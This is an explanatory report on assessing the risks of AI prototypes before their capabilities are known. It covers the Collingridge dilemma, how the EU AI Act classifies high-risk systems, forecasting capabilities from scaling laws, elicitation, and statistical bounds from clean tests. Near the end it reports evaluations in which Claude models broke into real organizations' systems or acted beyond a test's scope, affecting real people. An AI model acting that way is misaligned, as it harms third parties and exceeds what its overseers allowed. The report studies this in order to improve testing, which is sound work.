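# Assessing the risk of AI prototypes before their capabilities are known

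## What is assessed before a prototype is built, and why is that hard?

An ex ante risk assessment is one that a team makes before it builds a system or before anyone uses it. The team asks what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be and what it can do about it. In artificial intelligence (AI), teams often have to ask these questions while they are still planning a prototype, an early working version that they build to learn from and that may later become a product. There is little or nothing to test yet, so the team assesses a description of the system. The description covers the model the team plans to use, the data the system will read, the people who will work with it, and its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it (EU law defines the term more strictly).

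The habit of starting from a description comes from established risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work. A team first defines the scope, which covers the system's purpose, operating conditions and boundaries. It then identifies risks, analyzes them, decides which ones it can accept and reduces the rest. An error in the scope therefore affects every later step. Ziosi and colleagues add that most existing AI standards date from a time when an AI system did one job, such as ranking search results, so its scope was fairly easy to state.

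A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that developers build into other systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may add a chat window, a search function or a filter. A team in a hurry usually rents access to someone else's model and builds only the system.

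A capability is something a system can do in a given setup, whether or not anyone planned it. The setup includes the system's permissions, meaning the data it can read and the actions it can take. A model that can write database commands can't delete records in a system without a database, but it may be able to once the team connects one.

Systems usually keep changing after the assessment. Scope drift is the growing difference between the system the team assessed and the system in use. A trigger is an event or measurement that the team decides in advance will reopen the assessment.

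### Hazard, likelihood, severity and residual risk

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Suppose a clinic plans a tool that texts patients the date of their next appointment. The hazard is a text with the wrong date, and the harm is a missed appointment and late treatment.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for public bodies, has teams score likelihood and impact (its word for severity) from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Say the clinic puts the chance that someone misses treatment this way within a year at 60%. That falls in the band from 50% to 80%, which scores 4. It rates the impact at 3, so the risk scores 12. The clinic then has a receptionist check every date before the text goes out, and lowers its estimate to 10%, which scores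 2. A missed appointment is as bad as it was before, so the impact stays at 3 and the score falls to 6. The first figure describes the inherent risk, before any safeguard, and the second the residual risk, which remains after it. The clinic still has to decide whether it can live with a 6. (The score halved while the estimated probability fell to a sixth, so these scores are better for ranking risks than for measuring them.)

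Before the tool exists, every number in that sum is an estimate. The UK government lists four ways to make a good one: historical data, tests of the model, expert judgment, and experiments during the alpha and beta stages, when a team tries out early versions. A team with no prototype cannot run the experiments. Historical data are scarce, according to the guidance, because AI projects are so new. The team can test the model, but only apart from the system that will surround it. It therefore has to rely mostly on expert judgment.

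Mature industries can set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Ziosi and colleagues cite this limit as typical of safety-critical fields. Such a limit makes sense for a finished design in known operating conditions, but a prototype is unfinished and its operating conditions are not yet known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cautions in its 2023 AI risk framework that measuring risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it later.

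### The Collingridge dilemma

Other technologies pose the same difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know it has or will have those effects and are able to change it. He thought these two conditions rarely hold together. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

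Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 designers could easily have changed the car, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time the harms were plain, the car was hard to change because so many other technologies had come to depend on it.

Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He argued that because forecasts of a new technology fail, people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are found quickly and cheaply and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, such as keeping several options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error.

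Croy finds a gap in this advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it either. Croy responds by treating foresight as a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car in 1908, because so much about the electric car was already familiar.

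The record of regulation supports Croy on this point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety policy, accepts that knowledge and control conflict but finds that the strength of the conflict varies a great deal. Regulators have done well where they already understood how the harm comes about, even when the technology was new. They have also done well in civil aviation, where the risks are hard to calculate but operators can build in several layers of protection. The hard cases include general capabilities with many uses, and the article names AI among the technologies that are too loosely bounded to control easily.

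A prototype built on a general-purpose model belongs partly in each group. It may disclose a confidential file to the wrong person, and any records officer can explain in advance how that harm would happen. Staff may also find uses for it that nobody anticipated. Early assessors can therefore reach solid conclusions about risks like disclosure, but can conclude much less about the risks of unanticipated uses.

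Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Officials who act early may settle on rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed to harm. A project team faces the same choice on a smaller scale and a shorter timetable.

### Why rapid prototyping sharpens the dilemma

A prototype seems to be just what Collingridge recommended, because it is small and cheap and the team can throw it away. As long as that stays true, a poor forecast does limited damage.

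A prototype's design may change every week, so by the time a team has learned how one version behaves, some of what it learned no longer applies to the current one. The car, by contrast, stayed recognizably the same while knowledge about it accumulated. Meanwhile, colleagues begin to rely on the prototype, and withdrawing it becomes harder. Both halves of the dilemma can then arrive within weeks of each other, so that the team does not yet know the system well but can no longer change it freely. This argument is based on how such projects work, and measurements of how fast prototypes change would strengthen it. The UK government starts from much the same premise. Its guidance says that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against, and that teams can deal with risks most effectively if they find them at the outset.

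The component adds another difficulty because it can do more than the design requires. Developers commonly narrow a general-purpose model by giving it written instructions that describe a job and forbid everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They wrote 21 such job descriptions and asked the models 3,351 factual exam questions that fell outside the job. A model that kept to its role would have declined them all. Among the 12 models in their main comparison, the refusal rate in English ranged from 25% for a small Llama model to 99.9% for a Mistral model.

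The Mistral model scored high partly because it refused too much, including more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. The largest Qwen model refused about 99% of off-topic questions and accepted about 99% of proper ones. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, with parameters that anyone can download, and their exact scores are a poor guide to the models a team would choose today. The wide spread in scores matters more. An instruction can steer a model, sometimes very well, but the model still has the abilities it was instructed not to use, and an assessment that covers only the instructed job leaves them out.

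### Three unknowns

People assessing a prototype before it is built don't yet know what the model can do, what the team will add, or what users will do with the result. Considering these unknowns separately helps, because different people can resolve them at different times.

The model already exists, so its abilities can in principle be discovered, but even its developer knows only some of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict which behaviors will emerge when they train a model, and tests before release cannot reveal every way it may fail. A team that rents the model knows even less, since developers often don't share information about training data and internal tests. The team can still run its own tests from the first day.

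The team's later additions are a different sort of unknown because they depend on decisions it has yet to make. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the capabilities of these systems depend on the prompts, the tools that developers connect and other systems downstream. The team can't assess these connections before anyone has proposed them, but it can at least notice when it proposes one. It can't promise to notice when something changes with the model or the users.

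User behavior is the hardest thing to foresee from a design. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses cars as an example when making a related point. When engineers make cars more efficient, each mile costs less, so people drive more, and the extra driving can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. Engineers can calculate fuel economy from the drawings, but they can observe the extra driving only once people own the car. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in a medical setting in which AI models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers during more than 300,000 real interactions.

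The unknowns also affect one another. A new permission can give consequences to an ability that had none, and having more users makes it more likely that someone will discover that ability.

### An invented example: the housing office assistant

In this invented case, a city housing office takes two weeks to build an assistant that uses the office's policy documents to answer questions from five staff members. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model hosted on a vendor's computers, which the office reaches over the internet. Over the next three months, the following happens.

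| Week | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 | The office opens the assistant to 60 staff. |
| 5 | The assistant can read the case files of people who have applied for housing. |
| 8 | The vendor replaces the model. |
| 10 | The assistant can send email. |
| 14 | The assistant drafts recommendations on applications. |

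## What does a system's intended purpose settle, and when does it fail?

Before the housing office builds anything, the firmest thing it can assess is the assistant's stated purpose, which is to answer staff questions about housing policy. Product-safety law also starts from a stated purpose. If a company's engineers know that a stepladder is for use in the home, they can list the hazards, such as a slippery kitchen floor or a heavy user, and choose tests to match, such as loading the top step with more weight than any likely user would put on it. Without a stated purpose, they could not finish the list, because people might use a ladder in endless ways. The purpose also helps to settle who is responsible. The company answers for a ladder that folds under someone changing a light bulb, but it has a much better defense if a builder lays the ladder flat between two roofs and walks across.

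The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows this pattern. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the setting and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is whatever the provider has written or said about the system, including sales brochures and technical documentation.

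The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is a use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behavior. For example, a clerk might ask a tool meant for translating applicants' letters whether a letter sounds honest. The provider didn't intend that use but could easily have predicted it. Intended purpose decides whether the Act's strictest rules apply at all. Those rules require the provider to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse too, but they impose no such duty when the intended purpose falls outside them, however predictable the misuse is.

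### How purpose decides whether a system is high-risk

Among systems that remain legal, high-risk systems face the strictest rules. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, such as a machine, or a safety component of one, and other EU laws already require an outside body to check that product. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose includes a use in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential public services. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

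On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of Article 6 in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively, but they show how officials are likely to approach a case.

Under the draft, a provider must classify its system before supplying it or putting it into service. A high-risk system must meet the requirements from that moment, although the duties for Annex III systems do not start to apply until December 2027. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by having a person review the system's output before a decision is made. The European Commission calls the intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, and treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status.

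There is a narrower way out in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can exempt a system from high-risk status, even though its use is on the list, if the system's job is one of these:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
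- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The idea behind all four is that the system should not materially influence the outcome. A system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can pass the filter, but one that marks the documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" can't, because it makes a value judgment that the official may follow. Nor can any system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal matters such as someone's finances, health or reliability.

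The provider writes the statement of purpose on which everything else depends, and it also initially decides whether the filter applies. It must then write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider's decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Systems sold for almost any use

A company selling a general chat assistant can't list everything its customers will do with it. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission says such an assistant can be high-risk even if its stated purpose mentions no use in Annex III. If a provider's materials present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", without consistently ruling out high-risk uses or restricting what the system is for, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies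 in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent in all the materials.

Suppose a vendor's contract forbids using its office assistant in hiring, but its website shows a recruiter using the assistant to compare candidates. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk. If the vendor removes the example and repeats the exclusion in its instructions, contracts and sales material, it has a good case that the assistant isn't a hiring system, even though the software hasn't changed.

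Two days after publication, Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the passage changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), thinks the draft largely confirms its view that a customer who puts such a tool to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. But it also finds a presumption against the original provider in paragraph 12, which "may set a high bar". Many providers advertise their systems for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, and excluding high-risk uses in the small print may no longer protect them.

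BSA, a trade association of software companies, has asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and to keep intended purpose as the test. In paragraph 12, the Commission uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose includes, which is in tension with its placing foreseeable misuse outside that purpose two paragraphs earlier. Elsewhere in the draft, it refuses to infer purpose from ability. For instance, a system for evaluating tenders doesn't count as a recruitment tool merely because it could in theory assess a self-employed bidder.

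BSA's objection is narrower than it first appears, though, because foreseeability alone doesn't make a system high-risk under paragraph 12. The provider must also have presented the system as good for almost anything and failed to exclude the high-risk uses. That main rule would still stand if the Commission deleted the sentence BSA dislikes.

There is also a good case for the rule. Without it, a provider could sell its system to recruiters and use a contract clause to leave them with all the legal duties. The provider usually knows far more about the system than its customers do, and it can avoid high-risk status by excluding the uses it doesn't want and advertising accordingly. Under Article 25(2), a provider that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one need not help a customer who does so anyway, so it seems fair to require that the exclusion be genuine.

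But Paragraph 12 governs only what providers write. Even if a vendor excludes hiring in every document, a manager can paste in ten CVs and ask for the best three.

The wording of the draft guidance may still change. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, also wants clearer provisions and thinks several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's compliance guide, the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. There was no sign of a final version in early December.

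### The chat system at work

The draft deals mainly with what a provider intends at the time of sale. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, considers what happens after the sale. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper. Schnurr begins with a vendor that builds a chat system on a general-purpose model and doesn't offer it as a high-risk system.

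A company licenses the chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each candidate. Article 25(1)(c) clearly makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, because using the chat system for hiring changes its purpose to one that falls under Annex III. This applies even though nobody has altered the chat system itself.

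In the next case, a company gives the same chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarize CVs and transcripts, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

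The European Commission would exempt a tool that organizes the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, and a plain summary looks similar. It would not exempt a tool that assesses how well a candidate fits the job description, even if a person makes the final choice. Two people in the same HR department could therefore use the same assistant in different ways, only one of which would be exempt. But the test depends on intended purpose, and the company never stated that it intended either use. One could call the comparisons a new purpose that the company has tolerated, or misuse by its staff.

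CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems. It gives the example of a university whose teachers use the assistant to write exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. But with a high threshold, an employer could let an assistant influence its hiring for years without anyone having to assess it for that use. CERRE also assumes that the chat system was not high-risk when the vendor sold it, but under paragraph 12 of the draft, that would depend on how the vendor had advertised it.

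The hardest case arises when the vendor adds agentic features, which let the assistant plan, use outside tools and take a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose a company connects the assistant to its internal systems and an employee asks it to clear a backlog in the HR mailbox. The assistant finds forty job applications there and ranks them from strongest to weakest. That would be high-risk in a system built for the purpose, but nobody chose to deploy this one for recruitment. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) ill suited to such a case, because the article covers cases where someone has modified the system's purpose. The Commission's draft treats agentic systems as high-risk if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, but that purpose must still be intended. A vendor that described its assistant as useful for any office task might fall under paragraph 12, while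 one that had carefully excluded recruitment would have a strong argument that it did not.

These cases are difficult partly because there is no assessed baseline. A provider that builds a high-risk hiring tool assesses it for a stated purpose and records the result. If the tool or its use later changes, someone can compare the new situation with that record. The Act's rules on substantial modification (an unplanned change that requires a new conformity assessment) depend on such a comparison. The chat system was not high-risk, so it needed no conformity assessment. When the HR staff begin using it to compare candidates, the company has no earlier finding on how accurately it does this or whether it treats older applicants worse. The company may not know when the practice began. CERRE concludes that the rules on modification can't apply to general-purpose systems in the same way, and asks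 for guidance on systems that come to be used for high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff.

### Where a prototype stands

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. A team can therefore build a hiring prototype and run it on made-up CVs without meeting the high-risk requirements.

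The exemption ends sooner than many teams might expect. As CERRE explains, placing a system on the market means first supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service includes an organization's own first use of it for its intended purpose. A prototype can therefore lose the exemption without becoming a product, since it may already be in service if colleagues rely on it for real work.

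Testing in real-world conditions is also outside the exemption. The Act means by this a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the rules. For high-risk systems, Article 60 provides a regulated route. The provider needs a testing plan, has to register the test, works under the supervision of the authorities and must obtain the informed consent of the people involved. If it meets these and the other conditions, the test does not count as putting the system on the market or into service. (The supervised test environments that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes offer another route.)

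CERRE finds no equivalent of Article 60 for general-purpose models or for systems that aren't high-risk. The gap matters more for models, because a developer whose test falls outside the exemption may have to meet all the obligations for general-purpose models at once. Systems that aren't high-risk have few obligations under the Act anyway.

Developers regularly test unfinished systems on real people. They put new models on public comparison sites, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. They run A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and compare the results with those from the old one. They also give selected business customers a private preview. It is unclear whether these tests count as development, real-world testing or a first release. CERRE warns that if every outside test counted as real-world testing or a release, developers would face heavy burdens for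 a practice that helps them find faults early. If none did, a company could run a system on thousands of people while describing it as unfinished.

CERRE wants regulators to accept that testing with real users is essential and to avoid unduly strict limits, while making sure that the tests don't expose people to harm. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, and software companies would gain from a wide exemption. The supporters bear no responsibility for the paper's conclusions. The argument that early faults are cheaper to fix is still sound, and Collingridge would have agreed with it. It applies best where a failed test gives the user a poor answer. But an A/B test of a hiring system could deny an applicant an interview, and the applicant would probably never know about the test.

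Self-classification makes this part of the law less reliable. If a provider decides that the Article 6(3) filter exempts its hiring tool, the tool isn't treated as high-risk, so the Article 60 safeguards don't apply to its tests. Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on the provider's early judgment about whether the tool will influence decisions, and a test might show that judgment to be wrong.

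### When the housing assistant becomes high-risk

Suppose the housing office is in an EU country. It built the assistant for its own use, so it is the system's provider even though it rents the model. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant or withdraw them. The European Commission includes social housing among these benefits and services, and notes that applicants typically depend on the benefit and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

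The office's written purpose for the assistant is at first only to answer questions about policy documents. Under the draft, a tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, without analyzing the case, can pass the filter as preparatory. But a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits is high-risk, even though the official makes the decision. A housing clerk might ask the assistant which documents prove an applicant's income, or whether a mother of two who earns €1,900 a month qualifies. The assistant can attempt both questions on its first day, but only the first fits its written purpose.

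Opening the assistant to 60 staff in week 3 does not change its legal status, but makes it more likely that somebody will ask the second kind of question. In week 5 the assistant gains access to applicants' case files, and the office must specify what this access is for. The Commission would exempt a chatbot that only reports facts from a file, such as the applicant's age, and a tool that summarizes medical reports which the official must still review. If the office limited the assistant to similar work, it could rely on these examples, but would have to record its reasons and register the system. If the purpose included judging who qualifies or whose need is most urgent, the assistant would become high-risk in week 5.

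A careless announcement could have the same effect. If the head of the office wrote to all staff that the assistant could now help with every step of a case, that message would be part of the provider's own description of the system's purpose. By the reasoning of paragraph 12, that purpose would then include deciding who is eligible, because the office had described it broadly and excluded nothing.

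By week 14 the assistant is almost certainly high-risk, because it drafts recommendations on applications and the Commission specifically lists systems that evaluate social housing applications for eligibility, urgency or priority. A recommendation on an individual case can't count as preparatory, even if a clerk signs it. Once the high-risk duties are in force, the office would have to meet them before switching this function on. It could probably test the function first on closed applications, with no effect on anyone, and stay within the exemption for development. Trying it on people now waiting for a home would be at least a real-world test, and Article 60 would require their consent.

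The changes in weeks 8 and 10 barely affect this analysis. The vendor's new model does not change the system's purpose. Neither does permission to send email, if the office uses it only to confirm receipt of applications or return incomplete forms, which the Commission regards as narrow procedural tasks. But the new model may answer the same questions differently, and mistakes that only a clerk would have seen before can now reach applicants.

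## How well can a general-purpose model's capabilities be known in advance?

The housing assistant's answers may change when the vendor replaces its model in week 8, even though its purpose stays the same. How much could the office have found out about either model beforehand?

Some capabilities are new to the world, and even the developer discovers them only by training the model and trying it out. Others are new only to the team. For example, a clerk might paste in an applicant's letter in Polish and get a good English translation. The office had not planned for this, but the vendor and thousands of its other customers already knew that the model could translate Polish.

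Most prototypes use a model that someone has already released, so a team can read about many of its capabilities before writing any code. Developers often publish test results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and intended uses. But Ziosi and colleagues find that adoption of such documents is uneven and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

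Even a thorough system card can't cover how the model will work with one team's data, tools and prompts. A vendor may report that its model answers 95% of a set of law questions correctly, but the housing office needs to know whether the model will find the right rule in a long allocation policy that staff have amended eleven times, and what it will do when no rule applies. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants, say that good standard tests are hard to develop because research benchmarks fail to capture real-world complexity. Simple design choices can also change a test's result a great deal. For most teams, the main unknown is how a fairly well-documented model will behave in their own setup.

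### What developers can forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws are formulas that relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. They are reliable enough for a developer to train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

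Customers care about tasks, however, and a low loss doesn't guarantee a good score on any particular one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, review the connection. Two models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, which is encouraging. In the best case, a simple formula links the two quantities:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

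Here y is the task score, x is a measure of the model's loss on text kept out of its training, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit using small models. If the formula holds, they can calculate a large model's score from its expected loss.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the models got better, changed direction partway, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose abruptly after a flat stretch. The tasks came from well-known tests, so obscure material can't explain the irregular results.

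The experimental setup also mattered. Two research groups had tested their models on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean curve while the other's changed direction. The groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Many of the models were very small by commercial standards (one group's had at most a billion parameters). Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome the difficulty.

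In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which appeared only in models above a certain size, while smaller models did no better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model must get every digit of a sum right, steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden leap. Changing the score smooths out some jumps but not all of them. Some tasks also require a fully correct answer. A housing clerk adding up an applicant's income needs every digit to be right, so for that clerk the ability does arrive suddenly.

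Later methods do better by not assuming a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), from New York University, trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy at earlier points in training and its loss on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which assume an S-shaped curve. The network also worked for families of models that were not in its training data.

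This figure can't be compared directly with the 39%, because Lourie and colleagues counted the tasks whose curves had a predictable shape, whereas 1.99 points is an average error. A low average can hide large errors on a few tasks. The newer method also requires the model's scores from earlier in its training, which a vendor may have but the housing office doesn't.

Outsiders can still make rougher forecasts from public information. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods using 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. One method uses a release date to predict how highly the best model of that date will rank on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, and then converts the ranking into a test score. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points.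 The most accurate method replaced the votes with a summary of the models' scores on other tests and had an error of 8.2 points. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave an error of 12.5 points.

A team planning a pilot for next year can therefore make a reasonable guess at how well the best models will do on familiar tests, but it can't learn much this way about the particular model its vendor will supply. These methods also only predict scores on existing tests. They can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for, because there are no past scores to extrapolate from.

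### Elicitation and gains after release

A model's performance depends partly on the people using it. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from both the computing power spent on training and the context, meaning the text that a user or system supplies along with the question. The developer fixes the computing power before release, but each team using the model chooses its own context.

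Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out what a model can do. They may write better prompts, supply useful documents, connect tools or let the model check its work and try again. Much of this happens in the scaffold, the software around a model that passes it information, runs its tools and controls when it stops.

Pimpale and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems with solutions that a computer can check. Their simple scaffold gave the model a file editor and two ways to run commands, and allowed up to 50 messages per problem. The model solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, so a test using only the simple scaffold would have missed nearly half of the problems it could solve. The best scaffolds usually gave models more tools or more computing time, and often included knowledge of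 the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding a bug and for writing a test case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the gain could be larger or smaller for current ones.

Elicitation can also change a model's score by more than the typical error in a forecast. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 54% on this test with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation, a gap more than three times their method's typical error. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they predicted a gap of only 11 points, probably because people had put far less work into elicitation on that test. A small gap may therefore reflect only a lack of effort to improve elicitation.

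A prototype team does much the same work as these testers, usually without calling it elicitation. Suppose that in week 2 the housing assistant repeatedly fails to work out whether a family's income is below the limit, and the office notes that it can't assess eligibility. In week 5 the assistant gains access to the case files, someone rewrites its instructions to get better summaries, and it starts getting the income question right. The vendor has changed nothing. The office's note was accurate at the time, but it described the assistant with no files and a poor prompt. The office can prevent some of these gains by limiting the assistant's permissions, but not those that come from a better prompt.

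A model that usually fails at a task may also succeed if it simply gets more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines tasks where a model gets many attempts and only one has to work. Its examples include mathematics problems and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, 300 attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The 60 housing staff would make 300 attempts if each tried a forbidden request five times.

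For any one problem, the chance of repeated failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, so a modest number usually shows whether the model can solve it. The paper explains that the overall success rate on a set of problems improves much more slowly, because a small fraction of them have an extremely low chance of success on each attempt. New successes can therefore keep appearing long after the easy problems are solved. A tester who stops after ten failed attempts has shown only that success is uncommon in that setup, and the model may still have the ability.

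### What a clean test establishes

Teams also test for failures they hope never to see, such as a wrong answer or a leaked file. Suppose the housing office asks its assistant 300 policy questions, checks every answer and finds no mistakes. How high could the assistant's true failure rate still be?

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

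(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

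If 60 staff ask ten questions a day each, they reach 10,000 uses in 17 working days. The assistant's true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean trials can't rule out 100 mistakes in those 17 days. The office might accept that risk if the mistakes concern opening hours, but it shouldn't if a mistake means giving a violent man his former partner's new address.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the checker catches every failure. Asking one question in thirty different wordings gives much less information than asking thirty unrelated questions. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles, from 1% to 2% for 300 trials.

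Failures in large collections of tests are also easy to miss. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity evaluations for cases of its Claude models breaking into real organizations' systems. The search found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the search had missed a set of relevant records, in which the company later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

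Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 300 runs would show no failures almost 99% of the time. Even a careful small team can't expect to find such rare failures by testing.

### When use no longer resembles the trials

The 3/n bound applies only to uses like those in the test. Suppose the housing office runs its 300 policy questions in week 2, and by week 6 one question in five is about an applicant's case file. Out of 10,000 questions, 8,000 are still about policy, and the bound allows up to 80 failures among them. It sets no limit for the 2,000 questions about case files, so there could be as many as 2,080 failures in total, compared with 100 if every question were about policy. Nobody would expect a result that bad, but the test gives no reason to expect a better one.

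Replacing the model in week 8 also removes the bound for the policy questions, because the office's 300 clean trials were all of the old model. Any retesting by the vendor didn't use the office's documents and prompts. The office can rerun its 300 questions on the new model, which takes much less work than writing them did.

A model's failure rate can vary enormously between setups. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

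At the earlier rate of one in 23,500, we would expect no failures in these 43 runs. The comparison is rough because the models, the tasks and the kinds of behavior that counted as a failure all differed. In both cases the testers had also switched off safeguards that Anthropic normally includes with its released models, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary customers. Still, a low failure rate in one set of tests did not rule out a high rate in another.

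### Anthropic's tests on real websites

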